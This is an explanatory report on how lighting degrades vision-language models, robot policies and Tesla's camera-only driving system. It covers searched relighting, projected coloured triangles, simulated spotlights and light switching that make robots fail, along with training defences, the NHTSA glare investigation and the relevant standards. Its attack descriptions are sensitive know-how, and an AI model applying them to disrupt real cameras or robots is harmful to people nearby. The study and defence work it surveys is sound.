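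Liu and colleagues first relit the photographs with random lamp settings, then searched for harmful ones. They used the same kind of evolution strategy as Madan and colleagues, with 20 settings per round and up to 200 rounds. They report that this took about 40 minutes per photograph on a graphics processor. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column comes from running Zhong and colleagues' shadow search against the same models.

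| Model | Original photographs | Random lamps | Searched lamps | Searched shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 | 84 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 | 82 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 | 95 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 | 79 |

OpenCLIP lost 26 percentage points under random relighting and another 25 under the search. EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four, lost 5 points and then another 9. With 300 photographs, chance could shift some of these figures by 5 or 6 points either way, so the exact split between the two losses is uncertain.

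Liu and colleagues suggest that models with more parameters may be slightly more resilient. Size can't be the only factor, because Meta-CLIP and OpenAI's CLIP use networks of the same size but lost 34 and 42 points. The four models also differ in their training data.

The errors seem to be concentrated in certain photographs. Random lamp settings turned about 27% of OpenCLIP's correct answers into errors (26 out of 97). If every photograph had the same 27% risk under each new setting, three random settings would cause an error on 61% of them. But the search, with up to 4,000 settings per photograph, caused errors on only about 53% (51 out of 97). If it found nearly every photograph that can fail, about half of the photographs withstand almost any setting, and in the other half a random setting causes an error about half the time, so a few random tries would usually produce an error without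 a search.

The search may also have been weaker than one would expect from 4,000 attempts. As printed in the paper, the algorithm ends by drawing a random setting from the region it has converged on, so it may not return the most harmful setting it tried.

### New light or a redrawn object

IC-Light redraws the whole picture, so it can change the object as well as the light. It might blur a zebra's stripes or the lettering on a stop sign, and a wrong answer would then be partly due to the blurring.

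The researchers had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, rate how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale. The original photographs scored 3.65. Across the four models, randomly relit pictures averaged about 2.40, and those relit with settings found by search averaged about 2.15. Most of the loss in naturalness therefore came from relighting itself, and the search added little. The scores are rough. The random settings were not chosen to fool a particular model, so all four randomly relit sets should look about equally natural, but their scores ranged from 2.24 to 2.56. Human ratings would be better evidence, since GPT-4o might have its own problems with unusual light.

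EVA-CLIP classified 93% of the randomly relit photographs correctly, so the object must have remained recognisable in nearly all of them. Most of OpenCLIP's 26-point loss therefore can't be due to objects becoming unrecognisable, though smaller changes to the object could still have contributed.

This check doesn't work for the searched pictures, because a search that can choose among thousands of redrawn versions may settle on one in which the object is badly drawn. Terms in the search's formula are meant to discourage this by keeping the picture similar to the original, but the printed formula adds them to a quantity that the search maximises, which would reward distortion. This is probably a misprint. It would also help to relight each photograph with a map that matches its original light, and to ask people to name the objects in the relit pictures.

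### Questions about relit pictures

The researchers also used the pictures to test question-answering models such as LLaVA, which passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged correct.

| Model | Original photographs | Random lamps | Searched lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
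| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 40 | 19 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 57 | 44 |

LLaVA-1.6's performance fell twice as much under random lamps as under the lighting the search found, while OpenFlamingo's fell far more under the search's lighting. The search had run against the CLIP models that serve as these models' image encoders, not against the full models, so it is not surprising that the errors carried over. A model with a different encoder might have made fewer errors.

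### A coloured triangle

Relighting a photograph by computer doesn't show whether a real lamp could cause such errors. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, tried a triangle of coloured light, which anyone can project with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. Nine numbers describe the triangle's position, size, shape and colour.

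They first added the triangle digitally to the same 300 photographs. It had to fit inside a circle whose radius was at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so it could cover no more than about 5% of a square picture. The search lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 29%, Meta-CLIP's to 23%, EVA-CLIP's to 36% and OpenAI CLIP's to 11%. EVA-CLIP had kept 84% accuracy under Liu and colleagues' search, so it seems to cope well with the particular changes that search could make, but not with lighting changes in general.

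The digital triangle only loosely imitates light. The program lays a colour over the photograph at 50% opacity, and that colour can be dark enough to darken the scene, which a torch can't do. The study reports no results for triangles in random places, so we can't tell how much of the damage depended on searching for effective placements.

In the physical trials, the researchers projected triangles onto real objects and filmed them for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. Models described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink and mistook a backpack for a vase. These are selected examples, so they don't show the success rate over many objects. OpenAI's CLIP had the lowest accuracy with digital triangles but was among the harder models to fool with projected ones, so the digital ranking doesn't reliably predict the physical one.

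The question-answering models in both studies have at most about 7 billion parameters and are several generations behind the leading systems of 2026. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about how the newer systems handle light.

### A spotlight over the robot's table

A robot acts on a stream of camera images, so one mistake can change what its camera records next and lead to further mistakes. Vision-language-action models receive camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and produce a short sequence of movements. Developers usually build them by training a pretrained vision-language model further on demonstrations of the tasks.

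Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, added a spotlight to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The lamp stood at a fixed point above the table and shone on the centre of the workspace. The search could change six numbers: the hue, saturation and brightness of its colour, its intensity, its height and the width of its beam. It tried to make this score as large as possible:

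average distance from the usual path + 2 × distance at the end + 5 if the task fails

The search tested 300 settings, the first 50 chosen at random and the rest from regions where earlier ones had scored well. The goal was a single setting that would disrupt a suite of ten tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues had searched for separate lighting for each photograph. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed its task.

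| Model | Task suite | Ordinary light | Random spotlights | Searched spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 84.0 | – | 1.6 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 64.8 | – | 11.2 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 54.8 | – | 10.4 |
| SmolVLA | Spatial | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | Object | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-10 | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 |

Random spotlights alone accounted for 66 of the 81 points that SmolVLA lost on the Spatial tasks and 82 of the 89 it lost on the Object tasks. This suggests that OpenVLA's fall from 84.0% to 1.6% did not require a clever search either. Watanabe and colleagues likewise blame poor generalisation and think that an attacker would need no advanced knowledge. The failures could be dangerous near people, since the searched spotlight once sent the arm 115.5 cm away from its usual path.

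Pretraining on varied pictures evidently did not protect SmolVLA. Its image encoder came from a pretrained vision-language model and stayed fixed, but the part that produces movements was trained from scratch using only demonstrations under the simulator's standard lighting. That part could therefore rely on features that change with the lighting, as the toy classifiers trained under Light 0 did. The tests also included shadows and reflections, which the training pictures lacked, so even the results for ordinary light involve some distribution shift.

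### Random lighting in robot benchmarks

Other tests change the lighting without searching for harmful settings, and they show much smaller losses. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including lighting. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus results for the model ABot-M0, while *JevVLA* (2026) and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) report results for their own methods. The figures are success rates in percent.

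| Source | Lighting changed | Camera moved | Robot's starting position changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboSeed* | 94.9 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| *JevVLA* | 87.9 | 76.3 | 65.6 |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 98.3 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the unaltered tasks, so the lighting changes lowered its success rate by only about 2 percentage points, even though it had no extra training on the altered tasks. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't prove that light matters less to robots than camera position does.

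*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested the model GR00T-N1.7 at three strengths of each change. With altered brightness, it completed 62.0%, 66.5% and 61.0% of the tasks, so stronger brightness changes did not clearly do more harm. The model's success rate fell from 63% to 29% as the camera moved further.

"Random" lighting can therefore cause a loss of 2 points or of more than 80. Watanabe and colleagues drew lamp colours from the full range, including strong reds, greens and blues that few kitchens or factories have. They also used a different model, trained without any changes in colour or brightness. The results don't show which of these differences matters more, but predicting failures in a particular building would require sampling the light there.

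### Lights on and off in a simulated house

In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025, presented at CVPR 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues tested robots that follow written instructions through simulated homes. They searched for lighting that made the robot fail, changing only the brightness of a single light for the whole home. In each round, they ran the entire episode twice, once with the light slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker. They usually kept the setting that left the robot further from its goal, giving more weight to later steps, and stopped as soon as the robot failed.

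A second attack also switched the light on and off. At each step, a program worked out the robot's next move with the light on and with it off, and chose the setting that turned the robot further from its target. The table shows the percentage of episodes that succeeded in normal light but failed under each attack.

| Model | Task | Random constant brightness | Searched constant brightness | Searched brightness with switching |
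|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | Find an object | 23.2 | 60.4 | 96.2 |
| SPOC | Fetch an object | 75.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SPOC | Visit every room | 23.8 | 52.4 | 70.7 |
| FLaRe | Find an object | 12.2 | 47.3 | 52.7 |
| FLaRe | Fetch an object | 17.3 | 68.8 | 93.6 |
| FLaRe | Visit every room | 15.1 | 57.5 | 74.8 |

The exact timing of the switches often mattered little. When Li and colleagues switched the light equally often but at random moments, SPOC still failed in 85.9% of object searches and FLaRe in 47.9%. Timing mattered most when FLaRe had to fetch an object, where random switching caused failures in 74.3% of episodes.

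The results for constant brightness are harder to explain. In a separate test, the researchers ran SPOC on 200 object-finding tasks at each of 21 brightness levels, from 0 to 2. Its success rate rose and fell irregularly, with a gap of nearly ten percentage points between the best and worst levels. No single level was very harmful on average, yet the search for harmful levels found one for 60% of the episodes.

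One possible reason is that the harmful light level differs between episodes. A dim light might hide a doorway in one home, while a bright light might wash out the object in another. An average over 200 episodes would conceal these differences.

The robot also sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the light. In the paper's formulas, it samples each action from a probability distribution, so two runs under identical light can end differently. The reported percentages also can't all come from the same number of successes in normal light, which suggests that this number varied from run to run. If every repeat of a successful episode had an independent 23% chance of failing, whatever the brightness, four repeats would produce at least one failure 65% of the time, slightly more than the search achieved. Repeating the episodes with the light unchanged would show how many of the failures the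 light caused.

### Training that removes colour

Watanabe and colleagues also tried to protect SmolVLA by randomly altering its training pictures. They shifted all hues by up to 180° in either direction around the colour wheel, multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and made smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. This seemed to work, as the model trained on these pictures completed 78.8% of the Spatial tasks and 93.2% of the Object tasks under the searched spotlight, about the same as in ordinary light.

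On these two suites, the spotlight chosen by the search harmed the new model no more than random spotlights did. This could be because no spotlight in the allowed range affects the model much, or because the search was too weak or had targeted the ordinary model. The first explanation is plausible because the researchers found that the new model had largely stopped using colour. When they converted the camera images to greyscale, the ordinary model's success rate on the Object tasks fell from 89.4% to 10.0%, while the new model's barely changed, from 89.8% to 90.5%.

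The model ignores colour because of how it was trained. Shifting the hues in a training picture by a third of the colour circle can turn a red ball blue and a blue ball green. The instruction is still to pick up the red ball, and the correct movement still leads to the ball that used to be red. Over many such pictures, a ball's colour no longer predicts whether the arm should pick it up. The model could in principle identify the originally red ball by comparing the two hues, but that rule is much harder to learn. The LIBERO tasks rarely require the robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so ignoring colour barely affects performance there.

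To test this drawback, the researchers trained a real robot arm on two tasks. In one, the arm had to put a red ball in a bin. In the other, it had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. They also trained a version they call ChromaGuard, which uses the same random changes but leaves the hue alone. They call this adversarial training, as Zhong and colleagues do with their random shadows, though it involves no search. The table shows SmolVLA's success rates in percent, from 40 trials per condition with one ball and 80 with two.

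| Training | One ball, ordinary light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, ordinary light | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| All colours changed | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| Hue left alone | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 |

Training with all colours changed left the robot no better than chance at choosing between the balls. In ordinary light it succeeded in 39 of the 80 trials and grasped the wrong ball in 37. The model trained on unaltered pictures grasped the wrong ball only twice.

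A defence against changing light can therefore remove information that the task needs. As in Chen and colleagues' proof, different objects can look the same under different lamps, so a model that ignored every change in lamp colour couldn't tell a red ball from a white one by colour. Developers have to decide which changes to ignore for each task. Ignoring hue does no harm if a robot has only one ball to pick up, but the robot couldn't then use colour to choose between two.

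Leaving the hue alone did not help every model. π0.5, a larger model, succeeded with the two balls in 47.5% of trials after training on unaltered pictures and in 51.3% with ChromaGuard. In both cases, most of its failures came from grasping the wrong ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that pretraining left it poor at telling colours apart, and that preserving the hue in later training did not correct this.

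Varying saturation and brightness widely also mattered. When the researchers narrowed the range, SmolVLA still never chose the wrong colour in ordinary light, but its success under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 45.0%.

But varying saturation and brightness can blur other distinctions. Red and pink have similar hues and differ mainly in these two properties, so the researchers repeated the test with a red and a pink object. ChromaGuard again did best, with 82.5% success in ordinary light and 72.5% under the spotlight. In all 11 of its failures under the spotlight, the robot grasped the object of the wrong colour.

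## Tesla's cameras in sun glare

The robots in the previous section failed under lights that researchers had chosen, but on public roads the sun can impair a car's cameras. The best-documented case comes from a US investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road, vehicles and pedestrians.

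### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). It had received four reports of crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust among the causes of the poor visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury. The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y and the other three involved Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

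By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one person dead and one injured. On 18 March it closed the preliminary stage of its investigation and opened an engineering analysis, in two notices both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency must take this step before a recall, according to a Reuters report summarised in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), but the analysis can end without one. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

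On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those about individual crashes and internal tests, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The case still appears to be open, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an overview published after a separate crash on 13 October 2026, lists no recall or other outcome for it.

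Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that one set of Tesla's answers has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. NHTSA also doesn't state in its notices what conditions each crash happened in, so it is unclear how many of the nine involved sun glare.

We also can't calculate an error rate from nine crashes without knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, and how many crashes happened in those conditions in total. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage, but not for mileage by visibility. The agency also suspects the count is too low for part of the period, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept the company from identifying crashes consistently.

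### Knowing when the cameras can't see

When Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

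In 2024, the agency was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect when its cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. A camera system that sometimes can't see may still be safe if it detects this in time and the driver is ready to take over.

Timing matters a great deal. At 65 mph, a car travels about 29 metres per second. Suppose a driver takes 2.5 seconds to understand a warning and start braking, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

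29 × 2.5 + 29² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 133 metres

The warning therefore has to come at least 133 metres before a stationary obstacle, or about 4.6 seconds before the car would hit it at constant speed. A driver warned one second before impact would not have started to brake. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise fog or another obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

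Poor visibility is hard to recognise because a camera system that detects no car ahead gives the same result whether the road is empty or glare has hidden the car. The software needs other evidence that the picture is unreliable, such as large saturated areas or lane markings that disappear too soon. It also has to avoid giving too many false warnings. Suppose something seriously impairs the cameras during one minute of driving in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten are false. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 100 but catch only 70 of the 100 impaired minutes.

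Several of NHTSA's questions concern this trade-off. The agency asked Tesla for the numbers of correct, false and missed detections for two versions of the warning software, and for the thresholds Tesla used. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data, since the detector is a trained model and can have the same trouble with rare conditions as the classifiers in earlier sections. Another question covers changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking. Tesla's answers could show whether it set its threshold too high, but the questions alone don't show that it did.

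Drivers also have to notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain these changes and provide any studies of how they affected drivers. It says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. In its letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video that said it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

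FSD also uses a camera inside the car to check whether the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. But people are especially likely to wear sunglasses when driving towards a low sun, which is also when glare in the front cameras is most likely to require the driver to step in.

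### Lost, misread or unnoticed

Descriptions of these crashes often conflate three failures that have different remedies. The camera may have lost the information about the object, the model may have misclassified an object that was still visible in the image, or the warning system may have failed to detect that the image had become unreliable. The third failure can occur with either of the others.

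| Failure | Evidence that would show it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The camera lost the information | No trace of the object in the raw sensor readings | A better camera, or another type of sensor |
| The model misread the information | Another model, or a person, finds the object in the same readings | More varied training data, or a different model |
| The system didn't notice the problem | No warning, or a late one, while visibility was poor | A better detector and earlier alerts |

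The public evidence is strongest for the third failure, which NHTSA reports finding, and much weaker for the other two. The agency writes that the cameras' performance "degrades significantly" in glare and airborne dust or fog, but this could refer to either the image or the model's interpretation of it. NHTSA also mentions additional crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Either a degraded image or a model error could also have caused those lapses.

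A low sun can saturate the pixels in and around its image, and light scattered by the lens or a dirty windscreen can add brightness to the rest of the picture. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.05 and the road behind it 0.15. If scattered light adds 1 to both, they become 1.05 and 1.15. On a camera with 256 levels and a maximum of 1.2, the coat and the road are still about 21 levels apart, so a model that misses the pedestrian has failed to use a difference that the camera recorded. If the scattered light adds 20 and the exposure is reduced so that the maximum is 21, they are only about one level apart, and sensor noise can hide the difference.

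NHTSA allows for this in its letter by defining reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. It says wipers can clear rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and exposure compensation may help with light shining into the camera. Glare that the camera can correct would therefore not count as reduced visibility, though it is hard to tell which glare that is without the sensor readings.

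The agency has requested video of the crashes, both with and without the system's annotations. If people can find the vehicle or pedestrian in the unannotated video, the camera recorded at least some information about it. If they can't, the information may still be in the sensor's original readings, since ordinary video may contain less detail. Running several models on those readings would be a better test.

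People have trouble with bright light too. Redelmeier and Raza (2017), in *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight*, studied patients at a Canadian trauma centre and compared the weather at the time and place of each crash with the weather there a week earlier and a week later. The risk of a life-threatening crash was 16% higher in bright sunlight than in normal weather. They suspected that the light distorts drivers' judgement of speed and distance, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of glare alone. We would need crash rates for both FSD and people in similar light to decide whether FSD is worse in glare, and the investigation hasn't produced these.

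The human driver is also a weak backup in glare, because the same sun shines into the driver's eyes. A person who is driving usually notices the glare and can slow down or lower the visor, but someone who has watched FSD drive smoothly for an hour may be slower to realise that glare has blinded its cameras.

### Tesla's two fixes

Tesla has responded with one change to the warnings and another to the camera images. It began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

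"May have affected" could mean that an earlier warning would have prevented those three crashes, made them less severe, or made no difference if the driver didn't react. The update apparently would not have affected the other six, according to Tesla's analysis, but NHTSA does not explain why. The updated system might still have failed to detect the poor visibility, or it might have warned the driver too late. NHTSA is concerned about the system both as Tesla first released it and after the update. In March 2026, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it.

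The second change is what Tesla calls direct photon counting. Musk said on an earnings call in April 2025 that the driving software uses the sensor's raw readings without first processing them into an ordinary picture. According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed on the call that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

Raw sensor readings could help when the processing discards differences that the sensor has recorded. In the example with the coat, the coat and the road are only one level apart on a 256-level scale, but would be about 20 apart on a sensor with 4,096 levels. A model using these readings could find a pedestrian who would be almost invisible in the processed image. This could reduce the problem substantially, but raw readings don't restore detail where the sensor itself is saturated, and random variation in the arriving light can still hide small differences.

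NHTSA has asked for a technical description, all test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use photon counting. It also asks whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. It asks separately about the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", one of the two versions of the warning software, and whether Tesla adjusted the warning thresholds when it introduced photon counting. If the camera software can handle more glare, the old thresholds might trigger too many warnings. But if Tesla raised them too far, drivers would get fewer warnings in conditions that photon counting can't handle.

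The software has also changed since the nine crashes. In November 2026, FSD V15 was reaching its first users, and Tesla claimed a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla did not give the baseline for this comparison. One could also infer little about glare from an overall figure, because glare probably affects only a small share of driving.

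### A white trailer and reflective clothing

People sometimes cite an earlier Tesla crash as a case of a camera failing in bright light. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, hit the trailer of a lorry that was turning across the road. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver died. Tesla wrote afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky.

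Investigators did not establish that the bright sky caused the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2017 report that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path. The system did not identify this one, gave no warning and did not brake. The board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on Autopilot. NHTSA found in a separate investigation that the lorry should have been visible to the car's driver for at least seven seconds.

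Direct glare is also unlikely because the car was travelling east at about 4:40 in the afternoon, with the sun behind it. A white trailer can still have little contrast with a pale sky, which may have made detection harder. But the system might well have failed to brake for a crossing lorry even in perfect light, so the Williston crash is poor evidence about lighting errors.

Reflective clothing, which is meant to make pedestrians easier to see, can also cause trouble for automatic braking. In 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published night-time tests of three 2023 cars. Each car drove at 25 mph towards a dummy pedestrian crossing the road, under varied street lighting. The dummy wore dark clothes, a reflective jacket or clothes with reflective strips. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in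 88%, and both often did not slow down when it wore reflective material. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run.

The Subaru's success suggests that its cameras, at least, captured enough information to detect the pedestrian. The other two systems may have misread bright strips that didn't look like a person, or the strips may have saturated parts of their images. The tests don't distinguish these explanations, but they show that designers need to test their systems specifically on people in reflective clothing, because road workers and emergency crews wear it to be seen in traffic.

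### Radar and lidar

Another type of sensor helps most when the conditions that impair the cameras don't affect it. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure the distance and speed of objects. Sunlight hardly affects it, and radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light. The main weakness of ordinary car radar is its poor angular resolution, which can make it hard to tell a stopped car from a bridge or a sign above the road.

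Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light and builds a detailed three-dimensional picture. Because it uses its own light, a shadow on a car doesn't change the shape it measures. It therefore provides some information about shape that a single photograph can't provide with certainty. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* states that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. This is largely true of radar but less true of lidar, because fog and dust scatter laser light and strong sunlight can reduce lidar's range.

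Musk argues that radar made Tesla's system worse. According to Jalopnik, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more confusion than useful information. His argument has some merit, because the benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines data from both.

Suppose that in strong glare the cameras miss 30% of stopped vehicles and radar independently misses 10%. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a vehicle, it misses only 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, but it also brakes for false alarms from both sensors. If it brakes only when both detect a vehicle, there are few false alarms, but it misses 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%, more than with cameras alone. A better system would give radar more weight when the cameras are impaired, so even a car with radar needs some way to detect that impairment.

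In private messages published by Electrek's editor, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. It reports that Tesla engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

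An internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" may contain the company's evidence on the question. Tesla gave it to NHTSA earlier in the investigation. The agency describes it as relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has requested all related messages, tests and data. The document's contents are not public. Electrek thinks it almost certainly includes an analysis showing that radar detects situations that cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title.

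The other cases don't settle the argument either. The Model S at Williston had a forward radar and still hit the trailer. In the IIHS tests, the Subaru, which used two cameras, did better than the Honda and the Mazda, which each used a camera and radar. The systems also differed in their software, so the result doesn't show that radar did harm, only that adding a second type of sensor is not enough without software that uses it well.

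### How rules separate accidents from attacks

Engineering standards for cars cover natural and deliberate causes separately. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a system creates a hazard because its design or performance is inadequate, rather than because something has broken or someone has attacked the car. A typical example is a camera that works as specified but can't detect a pedestrian in glare. ISO 26262 covers broken parts and software faults.

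ISO 21448 asks manufacturers to identify triggering conditions, circumstances that can lead to such a hazard. For a low sun, engineers would estimate how often it occurs, how the system might fail and how severe the result could be. They can then improve the system, restrict where it operates or warn the driver, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers also have to look for hazardous conditions they don't yet know about. The standard covers foreseeable misuse too, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

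ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, deals with cybersecurity. Engineers using it identify what an attacker might want to damage or control, describe how they could do it, and rate each attack's feasibility and potential harm. How often a condition occurs in ordinary traffic matters little, since an attacker can create it on purpose. The two standards therefore broadly match the distinction between average-case and worst-case accuracy.

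The division between safety and cybersecurity works well for sun glare, which clearly falls under the safety standard ISO 21448. It works less well for a shadow that someone has deliberately cast on a traffic sign, because the attacker never touches the car's electronics. If the safety team leaves attacks to the cybersecurity team, and the cybersecurity team concentrates on networks and software, both may fail to test for such shadows.

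Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible remedies. Poor lighting fits under this paragraph. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised people to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address where appropriate.

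These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some kinds of face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

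Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars like those in NHTSA's investigation. The Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules, but it requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when adopting further rules on AI safety components in vehicles.
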